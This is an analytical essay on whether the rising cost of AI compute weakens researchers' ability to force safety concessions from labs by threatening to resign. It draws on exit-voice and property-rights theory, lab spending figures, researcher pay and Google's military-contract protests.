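# Does the Cost of Building AI Weaken Researchers' Power to Enforce Safety by Leaving?

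## How leaving can put pressure on an AI laboratory

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes conclude that their employer is careless about safety. They can argue their case inside the company or resign, and a few who resigned have founded rival laboratories. Anthropic began this way around the turn of 2021. According to the paper *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a group of senior researchers left OpenAI together over its approach to safety. The prospect of losing such people may make managers more careful. But competing with the leading companies now takes billions of dollars of computing power, and a researcher who resigns loses access to the company's computers. People disagree about whether the threat to leave still has force under these conditions.

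### What goes into a frontier model

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. To reach it, a company needs compute, data and researchers. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, which companies use to train and test their models and run them for customers. Engineers first train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of text, code and images. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the data well. Engineers then train the network on tasks whose results people or other programs can grade, so that it follows instructions and carries out work. Researchers also use compute to try their ideas in many smaller training runs before the main one.

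Researchers choose the data, design the network and decide which experiments get to use the chips. When they find better methods, later models can reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers who leave take much of this know-how with them, though confidentiality agreements may limit how they use it.

Capital intensity is the money a company needs for equipment and computing per employee. For example, a hypothetical company of ten programmers that rents servers for $100,000 a year needs $10,000 per employee, while a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 staff and $10 billion of chips needs $5 million. The programmers could quit and start again on their savings, but the laboratory's staff would have to find someone willing to put up $5 million for each person who left.

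A breakaway laboratory is an AI company whose founders left an existing leading laboratory. An incumbent is the laboratory they left or any other laboratory already at the frontier. A breakaway laboratory reaches frontier parity when it has a model that ranks among the five most capable on a recognised index, which is a published ranking that combines scores on many tests, or that experts credibly judge to be comparable. This standard is deliberately high because a young company can have famous founders and a valuation in the billions long before it has a model that can compete with an incumbent's.

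### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this problem come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Customers, members or employees who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives people a reason to try voice first. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied these ideas to AI researchers, on the grounds that nearly all of them are employees of fairly large companies or academic laboratories and very few own the business.

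Hirschman thought that exit affects voice in two opposite ways. Managers take a complaint more seriously when it comes from someone who could leave, because they have something to lose by ignoring it. But people who can leave easily have less reason to complain, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go. His example was the Nigerian state railway. Unhappy shippers could easily switch to lorries, and many did, so the railway lost its most demanding critics. The lost revenue hardly troubled managers who could count on public money, so the shippers' leaving did not improve the service.

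Hirschman (1974), a follow-up article with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, added evidence from emigration. J.S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War found a high socialist vote and militant labour in provinces that few people left, and the reverse in provinces with heavy emigration. Hirschman read emigration as a safety valve, with people who might have fought the landlords leaving instead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because MacDonald explained the difference between the provinces by their systems of land tenure, which may have caused both the emigration and the lack of militancy.

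In the same article, Hirschman revised two of the book's claims. He had treated exit as nearly free for anyone without loyalty, but now accepted that it can be expensive in purely economic terms. When a firm has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs, both sides lose that investment if they part. A laboratory and a researcher who has learned its systems are in much the same position. Hirschman also came to think that matters of public interest encourage voice. He wrote that people who dislike the taste of a food product buy another brand, but that they protest against a health hazard, partly because taking part in a public cause can feel rewarding. On this reasoning, staff would argue about AI safety before leaving over it.

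He also noted that people with nowhere else to go can use voice with unusual energy, as activists at the edges of the American parties did when they secured the nominations of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. So if expensive compute makes it harder to leave and compete, safety could either improve or suffer. Researchers could not threaten to leave as credibly, but more of those inclined to complain would still work at the laboratory.

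### What a departure needs before it can enforce anything

Researchers who enforce a safety demand by leaving are coercing their employer, in the technical sense used by bargaining theorists. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, that coercion requires the target to know what the other side wants and to expect that refusing will bring a loss worse than giving way. The target also needs some assurance, which may be unspoken, that giving way will spare it that loss. Schelling had wars and hostages in mind, but he said the same logic applies to labour disputes.

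For a resignation this comes to four conditions: a demand, a threat that the employer believes, a loss that the employer would feel, and a way to avoid the loss by complying. Suppose that a dozen researchers tell their managers that they will resign unless the company postpones a release until outside testers have finished with the model. Let *c* be what the delay would cost the company and *L* what it would lose if the dozen left. Let *p* be the chance, as the managers see it, that the dozen leave if the company refuses, and *q* the chance that they leave even if it agrees. Refusing costs *pL* on average, and agreeing costs *c* + *qL*, so managers who look only at the company's interest will agree when

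*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If the loss is $100 million, *p* is 60% and *q* is 10%, the threat is worth $50 million, so the managers would accept a delay that costs $30 million. If a competitor has offered the dozen several times their salary, and the managers therefore put *q* at 50%, the threat is worth only $10 million and the managers go ahead with the release.

People tend to overlook *q*. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars of international relations have likewise concentrated on threats and neglected the assurances of restraint that must accompany them. In their survey experiment, Americans read about a hypothetical confrontation with China and were more willing to accept China's demands when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. The experiment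 concerned states, not employers, but researchers in great demand face a similar problem, because the offers that make their leaving plausible also make it doubtful that any concession would keep them.

A resignation that follows no demand is a protest. It enforces nothing by itself, because the employer learns of the objection too late to keep the person by agreeing to a change. It may still inform the public or embolden colleagues, and it can make the next threat to resign more believable, since, as Schelling observed, people often show that they have the power to hurt by using it once.

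Arguments about AI laboratories often confuse whether someone would leave with whether their departure would hurt the laboratory. Whether they would leave depends largely on how the best thing they could do next compares with what they would give up, including salary, unvested shares, access to compute, and any influence they think they have by staying. Whether their departure would hurt depends on the laboratory's position. A junior safety researcher may be ready to resign, but the company might need only a few weeks to recruit a replacement. Losing a chief scientist could set a project back by months, but everyone may know that the chief scientist will never leave. Some departures even suit the employer. Hirschman argued that Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of disaffected Cubans emigrate because he wanted to limit open dissent without creating an all-powerful secret police, even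 though Cuba lost much skilled labour. A manager who is tired of an internal critic may similarly accept losing the critic's skills to end the criticism.

Counting publicly reported resignations gives a poor estimate of how much power researchers have. The most successful threats to resign are never carried out, because the laboratory gives way to a private warning and the researcher stays. Outsiders may never hear of these cases. The resignations that are reported happened after a threat failed, or without any threat.

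### Four routes out

When researchers leave to found a rival, the laboratory risks losing their work and facing a new competitor. This way of leaving depends most directly on raising capital, because the founders must persuade investors or chip suppliers to fund them before they can train a frontier model.

Researchers who leave to join an existing rival do not have to raise money themselves. But someone must already have paid for the rival's compute, so this route is open only while at least one well-funded competitor is hiring. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and *Pathways to AGI* describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers doing the same. Such moves would put little pressure on laboratories if all of them were equally careless. Hirschman identified this problem among dissatisfied customers. If they circulate among equally bad suppliers,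 each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none of them notices the discontent.

A researcher can also leave the industry and speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credit this with setting off a surge of public attention to AI risk. Speaking out requires no capital beyond enough savings to live on. Any harm to the employer comes from damage to its reputation and from how customers, recruits and lawmakers respond. However, *Activism by the AI Community* points to limits on what technology workers can say in public, even after they have left.

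Leaving as a group can strengthen any of these forms of pressure. A laboratory can usually replace one specialist, but if a whole team goes, it may have nobody left to train the replacements. Coordinating a group departure is hard, however. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, whose theory of critical mass holds that collective action starts only once it has a minimum number of people or amount of money. Below that number, each person risks a career for little effect and has a reason to wait for others to move first. A pledge to resign only if, say, fifty colleagues also sign reduces some of that risk. The group needs to raise capital only if it plans to build its own laboratory.

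Most departures from AI laboratories have nothing to do with safety. People leave for better pay or more freedom in their research, to follow a colleague, or to start an ordinary commercial company. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have had prominent safety-related resignations in recent years, but these occur amid steady ordinary turnover. A manager who loses people every month learns little from one more resignation without a stated reason, and can reasonably suspect that the person would have left anyway.

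### Three views and three measures

There are roughly three views on whether the cost of building AI has weakened researchers' threat to leave. Some people think it has, because researchers can no longer reach the frontier without billions of dollars from someone else, so incumbents have less to fear from them. Others think the threat is still strong, because people who know how to spend the money well are harder to find than the money itself, and investors will follow them. Still others think the cost of compute matters much less than it seems to, because researchers who leave can put pressure on a lab without founding a rival, either by joining competitors or by speaking to the public and governments that listen to them.

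The record of breakaway laboratories bears most directly on the dispute between capital and talent, and three measures allow the laboratories to be compared. Time to frontier parity is the time from a laboratory's founding to its first model that meets the definition above. Funding dependence is how much a laboratory's survival depends on investors or suppliers who can refuse it money or compute. The third measure is how many of its safety commitments the laboratory has kept. A safety commitment is a stated promise to limit, delay, test or govern AI development for the sake of safety. This measure is needed because a breakaway laboratory could catch up quickly and put pressure on the incumbent, but end up behaving just like it.

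## The case that the cost of computing has weakened the threat to leave

People who think the cost of computing has weakened the threat to leave argue that few can afford the compute a rival needs, and that those who control it decide who may use it. On this view, a researcher who resigns still has their skill but lacks the compute to use it. The employer knows this and can refuse the researcher's safety demands.

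Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and now runs it, holds something close to the first two steps. In a 2026 exchange on X, he wrote that AI's structure tends to concentrate power, mainly because of scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve as developers spend more compute on them. He thought that even publishing a model for anyone to download helps only somewhat, because it shifts power towards whoever has the most compute and chips. Amodei was defending regulation and did not discuss resignations. But if he is right, few people could now leave an AI company and start a rival, as he did.

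### What it costs to compete

The most quoted figure is the cost of a model's main training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it by spreading the price of the chips over their useful life and adding energy and staff. It found that the cost of the largest runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the current rate at 3.5 times a year. Each year, developers use about five times as much compute for training, while a dollar spent on chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance.

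Other figures suggest slower growth. Using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, Poleg found in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run had risen about tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since outsiders have had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

One training run is a small part of what a rival must pay for, because experiments, failed runs and serving customers also take compute. The web page *Private Company Research Note* repeats a remark by Amodei that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything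 else. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but if they are roughly right, compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's spending.

Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. This was triple the figure for 2025.

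The buildings that house the chips are more expensive still. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that can supply its computers with one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the equipment, this comes to about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the chips last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven. An older Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt, so the price of a gigawatt does not seem to be rising. But the sites are getting bigger, and Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

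As of November 2026, the largest AI data center by power capacity was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic. Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that site would cost about $86 billion.

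A new laboratory does not have to build any of this. It can rent compute, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for most of theirs, but it would probably get worse terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. The expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. To get the cheaper rate, a company has to promise payments years ahead. Anthropic's commitments have reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

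Anthropic can make such promises partly because it has customers. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, more than it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A new laboratory founded by a few researchers has no sales, so investors must pay for every chip it uses.

The first of two good objections to this step is that plenty of compute lies outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute held less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A well-funded newcomer could rent some of the rest, though perhaps not for long. If the two largest buyers held 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Supply is already tight. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion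 in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even this would not meet demand.

The other objection is that lenders will finance very large projects based on expected revenue. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This shows that a company with a successful product can raise capital, but it is weaker evidence about companies without one, whose investors set terms of their own.

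### Data as a second barrier

A rival also needs data. Anyone can collect public text from the internet, but the supply is finite. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites a projection that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality text between 2026 and 2032. As they do, they depend more on data they have to buy or make.

Developers license some of their training data from publishers and other rights holders. Early developers often trained on material first and faced lawsuits later. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over its use of pirated books, which BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* describes as the largest copyright settlement in US history. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every two weeks. A start-up with $1 billion could not pay such a settlement, and it would be negotiating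 with rights holders who now know what their work is worth.

Established laboratories also learn from their users. When a customer corrects a model's code or abandons a task, the laboratory finds out where the model fails, and it can train on the exchange if its terms of service allow. A newcomer has no users and will struggle to attract them until its model is good.

The third kind of data is tasks that experts write for training. To train a model to do a lawyer's or an engineer's work, a laboratory needs realistic problems and a reliable way to grade the answers, and it often has to pay lawyers and engineers to produce both. Researchers who resign may remember how they designed these tasks, but the tasks stay with the employer.

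The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that the largest firms' advantages reinforce one another. It says the same few firms control the data, compute, skilled staff and routes to paying customers, and can buy challengers or drive them out. It notes that the list of leading companies hardly changed in the two years after 2023, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had looked like challengers, relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for backing. However, the institute's list includes xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, so the market was still open then to at least one newcomer, though its founder was among the richest people in the world.

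Data is probably a lower barrier than compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs, including data. A newcomer can also buy data licences and commission tasks a few at a time, and only records of what users do are hard to buy.

### Who decides how the chips are used

A well-established economic theory supports the second step. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) observed that no contract can cover every situation. They defined ownership of a machine as the right to decide what happens to it when the contract does not specify. This right affects bargaining even if the owner never uses it, because it determines what each side would have if they failed to agree.

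In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extended the theory to employees who own nothing. They argued that an owner has power over people because the owner can shut them out from an asset they need for their work. In one of their examples, a chef cooks for a wealthy passenger on a yacht. The chef's skill at this is worth little without the yacht, so the chef has to come to terms with whoever owns it.

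An AI researcher is in a similar position with a cluster of chips. In an invented example, a researcher and a cluster together produce $100 million of value a year. The cluster's owner could get $50 million from it with the next-best researcher, and the researcher could produce $40 million elsewhere, so working together adds $10 million to what they could get apart. If they split this gain equally, the researcher ends up with $45 million, which could come as pay or as concessions on safety. If research comes to require so much compute that the researcher could produce only $10 million elsewhere, working together adds $40 million. The researcher still gets half of the gain, but their total falls to $30 million.

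In this theory, owning an expensive cluster gives little bargaining power over the only person who can run it well. If the next-best researcher could get only $20 million out of the cluster, the total would rise back to $45 million.

AI laboratories also rarely own their chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed deals worth up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". It is now arranging data centres of its own through long leases, as one would expect from Grossman and Hart, since a company has most reason to control the assets it cannot do without. A dozen former employees would have more reason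 than Anthropic, with its $17 billion in quarterly sales, to worry that suppliers might put their own needs first.

But suppliers also want the income. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, a competitor. An employer can deny a former researcher the use of its own cluster, but it can't stop other owners from renting out theirs, and the researcher needs only one willing owner. The second step therefore depends on how reluctant owners are to supply a newcomer, which in turn depends on how scarce compute is and how much the newcomer can pay.

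Researchers have fewer alternatives to industry than they used to. Someone who wanted to work independently of the large companies could once have hoped for a competitive machine at a university or government laboratory. An Epoch AI analysis of leading AI supercomputers, reposted by Human Progress, found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025.

Managers who control compute also have power over staff who stay. They can give a critic's project fewer chips without firing anyone, and the critic may then have little to show for a year's work.

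### Anthropic's prediction that the leaders would pull away

Anthropic made the capital argument when it was raising money in 2023. In a pitch to investors, which the news site TechCrunch obtained, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch them in later rounds. Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. A company raising money has a reason to tell investors that the winners will be hard to catch, so the pitch is better evidence of what investors wanted to hear than of what would happen.

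Anthropic correctly predicted that the cost would climb, and if anything its estimate was too low. The $1 billion it planned to spend over 18 months would now pay for about nine days of its compute. Revenue has also become very concentrated. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) calculated that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two.

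The models themselves have been easier to match. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On tests of cybersecurity skill, it performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai had spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, about a tenth of Anthropic's rate that year. Z.ai has probably spent more since, and a model half a year behind may not rank among the top five, but half a year is still a small lead for a company that was supposed to be out of reach.

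The leading companies also don't behave as if their lead were secure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get its models to build better models. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, but this one is hard to reconcile with a permanent lead.

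It is too early for a final verdict, because the later rounds that Anthropic had in mind have barely begun. Anthropic could also have meant only new companies by "anyone". If so, competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence either way, and the test is how breakaway laboratories have fared.

### When the employer can refuse

The last step of the argument is about bargaining. Suppose for simplicity that the researcher will certainly stay if the employer agrees to the demand. The letter *q*, which stood for the chance of leaving anyway, is then free for another use. As before, *p* is the chance that the researcher leaves if refused, and *C* is what the demand would cost the employer. Now let

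- *R* be the cost of replacing the researcher,
- *q* the chance that the researcher goes on to build a successful rival, and
- *D* the damage that a successful rival would do to the employer.

If the researcher leaves, the employer loses *L* = *R* + *qD* on average. The threat succeeds when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

In an invented example, a senior researcher asks for a delay that would cost the laboratory $200 million. The researcher has a 50% chance of leaving if refused, and a successful rival would do $10 billion of damage.

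| Situation | *R* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is cheap | $50m | 10% | $1,050m | $525m | $200m | Yes |
| Compute is expensive | $50m | 0.5% | $100m | $50m | $200m | No |
| Compute is expensive and the researcher directs more of it | $500m | 0.5% | $550m | $275m | $200m | Yes |

The first two rows show the capital argument in its strongest form. The researcher is the same in both, and the demand is equally reasonable. Only the researcher's chance of building a successful rival, *q*, differs, and it is much lower in the second row. That alone turns a threat the employer would have taken seriously into one it can ignore. With these numbers, the threat stops working once *q* drops below 3.5%.

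The third row has the opposite effect. When a laboratory spends more on compute, each senior researcher decides how to use more of it. Picking the wrong design for a $1 million experiment wastes $1 million, but picking the wrong one for a $500 million training run can waste most of $500 million, along with months in which competitors move ahead. The better a researcher's judgement, the more it costs to lose them. In May 2026, Epoch AI put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any major public technology company. These are averages, and most of the revenue would keep coming in if one person left, but they show how much business now depends on relatively few people.

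*R* could also fall if AI systems can do more of the research, because an employer with plenty of chips could use AI to replace some of the people who leave. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, Rijo reports. The value of *p* may also fall, along with *q*, because people who see no prospect of building a rival have one less reason to leave. In the third row, the threat fails if *p* drops below about 36%.

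If *C*, *R* and *D* all grew tenfold, the threat would work in exactly the same cases as before, so higher spending alone favours neither side. The invented figures are small by current standards. $200 million is little more than one day of Anthropic's sales, so a month's delay to an important model could cost far more. A successful rival could also do much more than $10 billion of damage to a company of that size. In the second row, damage above $70 billion would make the threat work again, even with only a 0.5% chance of a successful rival.

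Expensive compute could either weaken or strengthen researchers' threat to leave. It weakens the threat if the chance of building a rival falls faster than the damage a rival could do rises, and if the cost of replacing researchers does not keep up with the cost of what they demand. But if losing the people who direct the compute becomes expensive enough to outweigh this, the threat grows stronger. Only evidence about real laboratories can settle which effect is larger.

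## The case that scarce researchers still hold the power

Investors have billions of dollars to put into AI, but few people can turn the money into a leading model. Those who think researchers still hold the power conclude that any researcher whose departure would hurt a lab can find someone else to pay for the chips. Their best example may be Noam Shazeer, who left Google and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology, in a deal that also brought Shazeer back, according to Fortune (2026). He then co-led Google's Gemini models before leaving again in June 2026 for OpenAI.

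Weeks later Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues resigned to start their own company. Google agreed to invest in it, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The investment suggests that Google thought highly of them. It also gives Google a share of whatever they build, so Google loses less by their departure than if a competitor had funded them.

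### Why the early protests succeeded

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing. He thought their scarcity gave them a lot of power. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, opened *Activism by the AI Community* with this remark. Belfield attributed AI activists' early successes to the shortage of skilled people and to a shared culture, in which researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same sites and broadly agreed on what they would not work on.

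Belfield used five factors from labour economics that determine employees' bargaining power, and judged that four of them favoured AI staff. The first is the product. Online services need constant upkeep, so an employer can't wait out a dispute. Bad publicity is also a greater risk for a company that serves the public, like Google, than for one with a few large clients, like the defence contractor Palantir. The second is the way the work is done, since laboratories depend on highly skilled people and can't run with minimal staff. Third, demand for these people exceeded supply, and in 2018 specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Fourth, many were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

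The factor that favoured employers was the structure of bargaining. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield's forecast depended on demand for AI specialists keeping up with supply, because universities were training many more of them and a surplus would weaken staff. It also depended on newcomers sharing the older researchers' commitments, which was uncertain now that the field no longer met at a few small conferences. He expected staff to lose some power if companies moved from research towards applying existing methods, because the work would then require less skill.

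Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation even for the period Belfield studied. In 2018 employees of several companies also wrote open letters against working with the US immigration agencies. They were about as hard to replace as the staff who protested against military work, but Belfield could not identify a clear success from their letters.

The venture capitalist Roy Bahat made a bolder version of the argument in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written at the start of Donald Trump's second term. An AI specialist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat thought that the number had since grown, but that very few people could advance the frontier, and that losing staff could therefore be fatal to a laboratory. He called these employees society's first and last line of defence against AI's risks. They know which fixes would work,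 and can change how a company tests a model long before a legislature could pass a law.

Bahat conceded that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, and that the company's leaders control the training budget. He also accepted that when people resign because they cannot change their company's direction, others replace them. In doing so, he granted much of what the capital argument depends on. Someone who can influence many small decisions about testing may still have no say over whether the company trains the next model.

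The figure of 100 people is one unnamed person's guess. Bahat also has a financial interest, since venture capitalists make money by backing people who leave their employers. But he knows first-hand what investors will pay for, which is the point in dispute.

### Power without ownership

In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, power belongs to whoever owns the assets that other people need for their work. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that power can also come from access to a critical resource, meaning something scarce that production depends on, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. An employee with access can specialise in the resource until it produces more with them than with anyone else. They can then remove that extra value by leaving, even though they own nothing. Access also rewards effort better than ownership does, because it gives power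 only to people who have specialised.

Suppose a laboratory lets a researcher work on its largest training runs, and after two years the researcher can tell early when a run is going wrong. The laboratory owns or rents the chips and can lock the researcher out at any time, but it would then waste money on failed runs that the researcher would have stopped.

Rajan and Zingales returned to the subject in 2001 in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, which describes how Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, left after institutional investors tried to cut his pay. He took many key executives and some important clients with him. The shareholders still owned the company but had lost a sizeable part of the business, because those colleagues and clients had learned to work with him and were less productive without him.

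AI researchers also sometimes leave in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, as Nolan reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Dean's co-founders include three other well-known Google researchers. When a group leaves together, the employer loses a working team as well as its most famous member.

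This theory answers the ownership argument well only if people who leave can replace the equipment they leave behind. Rajan and Zingales wrote that staff could break away because capital had become easy to raise, which let them buy the same equipment as their old employer. If a group can't raise the money, or nobody will sell it enough chips, the owner of the existing equipment regains the advantage. In both theories, power belongs to whoever controls the thing that is hardest to replace, but neither theory establishes whether in AI that is the cluster or the people who run it.

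AI laboratories use two methods that Rajan and Zingales described for strengthening an employer's position. One is to pay staff in shares that become theirs only if they stay for some years. The other is to innovate so fast that the technology a departing group left with is out of date by the time the group has filled the gaps in its team.

### What high pay proves

Pay is the most direct evidence that leading researchers are scarce. Bahat put packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. In mid-2025 Meta reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to people at rival laboratories (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei refused to match the offers and said many Anthropic staff had turned them down. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired in the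 previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, Anthropic was paying more than any other AI laboratory by the summer of 2026. Even the highest-paying companies were losing people, and a few hundred researchers seemed to be moving between the same companies.

Movement between laboratories has increased too. The data company Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reports that, according to Zeki, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the last year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki relies on public information and may miss some people, but gaps in the data are unlikely to explain a fall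 this large.

A company would not offer someone $100 million unless it expected to gain at least that much. In the bargaining formula, this suggests that the cost of replacing a leading researcher can be very high. The offer is weaker evidence of what a researcher is worth to the current employer than to the bidder. Meta was behind and may have stood to gain more from one expert than OpenAI, which had many, stood to lose.

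High pay also gives an employer a way to keep people without doing what they ask. Suppose ten researchers threaten to resign over safety and each would stay for a bonus of $15 million. The employer can keep all ten for $150 million, and will prefer this to any safety measure that costs more. It may not need to pay all of them. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a few retention bonuses of that size could break up a group of senior staff. Once some accept, the others no longer know who is serious, and each doubts that resigning alone would achieve anything.

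Money does not sway every researcher. The Anthropic employees who refused Meta's offers cared about something else, and a researcher who has already earned $20 million can afford to resign on principle. But how many such people a laboratory has depends on whom it hires. The Next Web repeats a report that Amodei has begun to worry that new staff are joining for the money. If so, Anthropic will have more people whom a bonus could persuade to stay, partly because its own pay is high.

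Pay is good evidence that a departure would hurt the employer, but it doesn't show that staff can use the threat of leaving to win safety concessions. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan mostly reasons unrelated to safety for the recent departures, including cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and shares in companies about to go public. An employer can address all of these without changing its safety policy.

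### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

Hundreds or thousands of Google's staff protested against its military work in both 2018 and 2026, so we can see whether their power lasted. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. When Google's role became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that Turner values at $10 billion. Belfield treated the staff as a veto player, meaning that military work could not spread through the industry unless staff, managers and the government all agreed to it.

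Google then moved back towards the military in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth a total of $9 billion, according to The Next Web. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to drop its military contracts in a letter obtained by TIME. In February 2025 the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for AI leadership.

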